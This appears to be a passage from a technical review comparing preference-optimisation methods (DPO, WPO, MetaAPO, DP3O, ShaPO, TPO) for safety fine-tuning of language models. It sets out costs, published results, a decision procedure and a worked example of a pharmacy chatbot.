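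Standard rejection sampling keeps an answer with reward $r$ with probability $e^{(r - r_{\max})/\beta}$. In the earlier three-answer example, with $\beta$ at 0.5, this keeps 2% of the full instructions, 14% of the vague warnings and every refusal. Sixty-four samples would contain about 38 sets of instructions, 19 warnings and 6 refusals. About 10 of these would be kept, and two thirds of those would be refusals, as under the optimal policy. Deng and colleagues instead rank the starting model's answers without this filtering, so their pool still has that model's mix of answers.

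A larger sample is also more likely to include a safe answer. If a policy answers safely 5% of the time, eight samples contain no safe answer 66% of the time, compared with 4% for 64 samples. But sampling once can take more compute than sampling every epoch. Generating and scoring 64 answers takes 128 forward passes per prompt, and three epochs of training add 18, for a total of 146. Online DPO with eight samples per epoch takes 69. Liu, Zhao and colleagues report gains over DPO of 1.1% and 33.1% on two general tasks in an automatic side-by-side comparison. These gains differ so much that they give little idea of what to expect in safety training.

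Weighted preference optimisation (*WPO*, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) requires no new answers. It gives existing pairs more weight the more likely the current policy would be to write them, which adds negligible computation because DPO already calculates these probabilities. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that a correct adjustment for off-policy data would instead divide a pair's current probability by its probability under the policy that wrote it. If one pair's probability has fallen from 0.2 to 0.1 and another's has risen from 0.01 to 0.05, WPO gives the first pair twice the weight of the second. The correct ratios, 0.5 and 5, give the second ten times the weight of the first. WPO nonetheless consistently improved on DPO in that paper's own experiments.

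Weighted preference optimisation (WPO) may suit safety training less well. A model that nearly always complies with harmful requests gives refusals a low probability, so WPO gives less weight to the pairs that would teach it to refuse. Like any reweighting method, WPO also can't add a kind of answer that the data lacks.

Meta-weighted online sampling (MetaAPO), from *Alignment Through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), generates new answers only for some prompts. It first scores how well the current policy agrees with each existing pair, using the logarithm of DPO's implied preference. A small network converts this score into a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. With probability $1-w$ (30% at a weight of 0.7), the policy writes several new answers to the prompt, and a reward model picks the best and worst. The policy then trains on the old pair with weight $w$ and the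 new pair with weight $1-w$. In the published algorithm, prompts that aren't sampled are left out of that round. The small network learns during training which scores should lead to new answers.

Yang, Xu and colleagues report better results than existing methods on three general chat benchmarks, with 42% less online annotation. The reduction in total computation is probably smaller, because the method first scores every old pair and then trains on two pairs for each selected prompt. With eight answers per prompt and a ready-made reward model, it would take about 18 forward passes per prompt, compared with 22 for one epoch of online DPO.

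The agreement score can also miss likelihood displacement. In the fake-ID example, the score would have risen even as the refusal became less likely, so the method might have skipped sampling just when new answers would have revealed the problem.

### DP3O and the value of an explicit preference model

Zhang, Zhou and Cai ask why iterative DPO often does better than offline DPO even when both use the same labelled pairs. This is puzzling because the reward model that labels new answers in iterative DPO is fitted to those pairs, so it can't contain more information about preferences than they do.

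They attribute much of the advantage to the reward model itself, which they call an explicit preference model, in contrast to DPO's implicit reward. To compare the two, they used 4,700 prompts from Anthropic's dialogue data. A separately trained Mistral 7B model relabelled the pairs and later judged the trained policies. The explicit model started from the same Pythia checkpoint as the policy, with a linear layer added to produce a score. It estimated preference probabilities more accurately than the DPO-trained policy and was better at picking the best and worst of 2 to 16 new answers.

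One reason may be that DPO is more prone to memorising labels. When the researchers trained on random labels for three epochs, DPO's training loss fell almost to zero, while the explicit model's stayed at the level of guessing. They note that with Pythia 1.4B the explicit model's output layer has about 2,000 weights and the policy's has 103 million. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because the layers below were the same size in both and could probably have memorised the labels too. The experiment therefore shows what a network tends to learn under each kind of training rather than what it could learn.

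Their method, DP3O (distilled preference probability policy optimisation), fits an explicit model to the existing pairs and uses its confidence $\hat p$ in the labelled order to set the policy's target:

$$\text{target} = \lambda + (1-\lambda)\,\hat p.$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives ordinary DPO. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives conservative DPO with the reward model's confidence as the target, which is the loss Deng and colleagues use. Values in between give the original label some weight. If the reward model's confidence in the labelled order is 0.30, the target is 0.44 with $\lambda$ at 0.2 and 0.65 with $\lambda$ at 0.5. Every value below 1 that the researchers tried did better than ordinary DPO.

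Their average win rates for Pythia 2.8B roughly separate the effect of new answers from the effect of the explicit reward model.

| Answers | No explicit model | Explicit model, labels treated as certain | Explicit model, confidence as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing pairs | 63.3% (DPO) | Not reported | 68.0% (DP3O) |
| New answers over three rounds | 66.8% | 72.7% (iterative DPO) | 74.3% |

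New answers add 3.5 points without an explicit reward model and 6.3 with one. The explicit model's confidence adds 4.7 points on existing pairs and 7.5 on new answers. Both therefore help on their own, and each adds more when combined with the other.

The abstract describes DP3O as comparable to iterative DPO, but in this experiment it closed only half the gap between DPO and iterative DPO. It took 1.55 hours to train, compared with 0.92 for DPO and 2.67 for iterative DPO. On larger models, its advantage over DPO in length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was smaller, at 2.5 points for Mistral 7B and 1.1 for Llama 3 8B, and none of these results comes from a safety test.

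### Whether this explains the hidden-state method's gains

Deng and colleagues' hybrid reward is also an explicit preference model. They credit their method's lower toxicity to reduced distribution shift. But about two thirds of its advantage over DPO on Llama 2 7B came from switching to new pairs. The switch changed the labels as well as the answers, so better labels could explain some or all of that two thirds.

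One run in the ShaPO experiments by Yang, Tao and colleagues comes close to the missing control. They kept the existing PKU-SafeRLHF pairs but replaced the labels with confidences from a 7B reward model trained to measure harm. On four unfamiliar sets of harmful prompts, Llama 3 8B's average rate of unsafe answers fell from 28.8% to 17.3% as measured by MD-Judge, and from 16.9% to 7.0% as measured by the Nvidia judge. The policy was trained on no new answers, so a smaller mismatch between the policy and its data can't explain the improvement. The run is an imperfect control for Deng and colleagues' method, because the reward model was a full network and may have learned from more labels than the policy's training pairs contained.

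An explicit preference signal therefore explains the hidden-state method's gains at least as well as the removal of shift does. This explanation also needs fewer assumptions, since an explicit signal works whether or not the policy's set of likely answers stays stable during training. But Zhang, Zhou and Cai's results suggest that sampling from the policy probably contributed too. Training on the public pairs with the hybrid reward's confidence would show how much. Toxicity near 22% would mean that most of the gain came from the reward signal, and toxicity near 26% would mean that most of it came from the newly sampled answers.

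### Objectives built for robustness

Several other methods keep the existing answers and change the training objective. They address different kinds of shift, so they complement sampling new answers more than they replace it.

Jian and Yang designed TPO to handle shifts in user groups, prompts and preferences, with a separate component for each. It gives more weight to the group with the highest loss, trains on slightly altered versions of the prompts' internal vectors, and adds a penalty for uncertain preferences. A developer could treat types of harm as groups, so that poor results on privacy requests would receive more weight instead of being hidden in the average. The error bound in TPO's guarantee shrinks with the fourth root of the smallest group's size, so halving it would take 16 times as much data from that group.

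ShaPO, from Yang, Tao and colleagues, addresses a different weakness, which is that small changes to a model's weights can undo its safety training. They fit a linear probe for safety to the final layer's hidden states and select the 1% of internal vectors most closely aligned with it. At regular intervals during training, they find the small change to those vectors that would raise the loss most, then update the model using the gradient at that altered point. They test the method under prompt shift and with deliberately flipped labels. Like TPO, ShaPO doesn't address policy-data mismatch.

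All the runs below trained Llama 3 8B on the same release of PKU-SafeRLHF. Each figure is the rate of unsafe answers, averaged over four unfamiliar sets of prompts and two judges.

| Objective | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| cDPO with fixed smoothing | 30.7% |
| DPO | 22.9% |
| rDPO (for noisy labels) | 4.0% |
| Dr. DPO (for noisy data) | 2.1% |
| ShaPO, existing labels | 1.4% |
| ShaPO, reward-model confidence | 0.7% |

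A very low rate of unsafe output was evidently possible with the existing answers. rDPO and Dr. DPO already achieved most of the improvement over DPO. ShaPO's own contribution is easier to see when it was added to ordinary DPO, where it lowered the unsafe rate measured by MD-Judge from 28.8% to 26.3%.

The success of rDPO suggests that wrong labels were a large part of the problem, but it may also reflect how long each method keeps training on a pair. Fixed smoothing stops once the pair reaches its target, while rDPO keeps pushing the answers apart even after the model clearly favours the preferred one. The lowest rates may come partly from models that refuse almost everything. The main results include no test on harmless prompts, so a developer should run XSTest or something similar before adopting any of these objectives.

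### The options side by side

The figures show how much compute or time each remedy takes in training, relative to DPO on existing pairs. Most are based on the earlier count of forward passes, assuming cached generation and eight samples per prompt unless stated otherwise. The figure for DP3O is measured time.

| Remedy | New answers | What supplies the preference | Cost | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
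| SFT on safe answers | None | Safety labels | 0.5 | Safer models, but harmful if the answers are unsafe |
| Online DPO | Every epoch | Separate reward model | 3.8 | Lowest average toxicity in Deng and colleagues' tests |
| Statistical rejection sampling | 64 per prompt, once | Separate reward model | 8 | Gains on general tasks |
| WPO | None | Existing labels | About 1 | Consistent gains over DPO |
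| MetaAPO | For selected prompts | Existing labels and a reward model | 3 | Gains on general chat |
| DP3O | None | Reward model fitted to the same pairs | 1.7 | Half of iterative DPO's gain in dialogue |
| Hidden-state reward | Once | Small classifiers on the policy | 1.4 | Toxicity between DPO's and online DPO's |
| ShaPO | None | Existing labels or a reward model | Up to 2 | Very few unsafe answers to unfamiliar prompts |
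| TPO | None | Existing labels | Extra passes to alter prompts | Gains under several kinds of shift |

### A decision procedure

The following order puts the cheap measurements first. The thresholds are rules of thumb, not published results.

1. **Measure the distance from the desired behaviour.** Sample eight answers to each of 500 held-out harmful prompts and have a safety classifier label them. If more than one prompt in ten has no safe answer, start with SFT on safe answers and measure again.
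2. **Look for a reward model to trust.** Have each candidate choose the best of the eight answers, and judge the choices with a classifier that played no part in training it. A useful reward model should achieve at least half of the possible reduction in unsafe answers.
3. **If no separate reward model passes, try the hidden states.** Anyone who holds the model's weights can read them, but a hosted fine-tuning service may not provide them. Fit the small classifiers and give them the same test.
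4. **If nothing passes, don't sample repeatedly.** Remove doubtful pairs and train on the rest, with a robust objective if labels are noisy. Collecting more human labels will probably help more than generating more answers.
5. **If a reward model passes, let the budget decide.** With very little computation, use its confidence as the target on existing pairs. With more, sample once and rank the new answers. With enough for several rounds, test halfway through training whether new samples still help.
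6. **Test unfamiliar and harmless prompts separately.** If the model is safe on familiar requests but fails on new types, add more varied prompts or use an objective such as TPO.

Suppose a small company is adapting an open 8-billion-parameter model to answer customers' questions for a chain of pharmacies. It has two A100 GPUs, 10,000 prompts that seek dangerous information about medicines, and a public set of safety pairs that rarely mentions medicines. At first, 45% of the model's answers are unsafe, and 150 of the 500 prompts tested have no safe answer. Re-ranking would help little on those 150 prompts because there are no safe answers to choose, so the company starts with SFT. It instructs the model to handle the requests safely, keeps the answers that a classifier accepts, and fine-tunes on them without the instruction. Afterwards, 28% of the answers are unsafe, and only 25 prompts have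 no safe answer.

A perfect choice from each pool would be unsafe 5% of the time. A public 7B reward model makes unsafe choices 9% of the time, and a hidden-state model fitted to the public pairs does so 15% of the time. The public model achieves 19 of the possible 23 points of improvement, and the hidden-state model achieves 13. Both pass, but the public model is clearly better, and the company can afford to run it.

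Sampling eight answers to all 10,000 prompts would take five to six hours on the two GPUs at the speed Tsai and colleagues achieved. The company samples once, ranks the answers with the public model and uses that model's confidence as the training target. Halfway through training, it continues one copy of the policy on the same batch and another on new samples. If the first copy gives unsafe answers to 11% of the test prompts and the second to 6%, the difference is larger than the margin of error of about 3.4 points, and another round of sampling is worthwhile. Before starting another round, the company checks that the policy still answers customers who ask for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol.

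The hidden-state model would have been the better choice if the company had found no suitable public reward model, perhaps because its customers write in a language that none covers well. The company would also have needed people to label some of the policy's answers in that language, because it could not have used the public pairs to check whether the classifiers still worked there.
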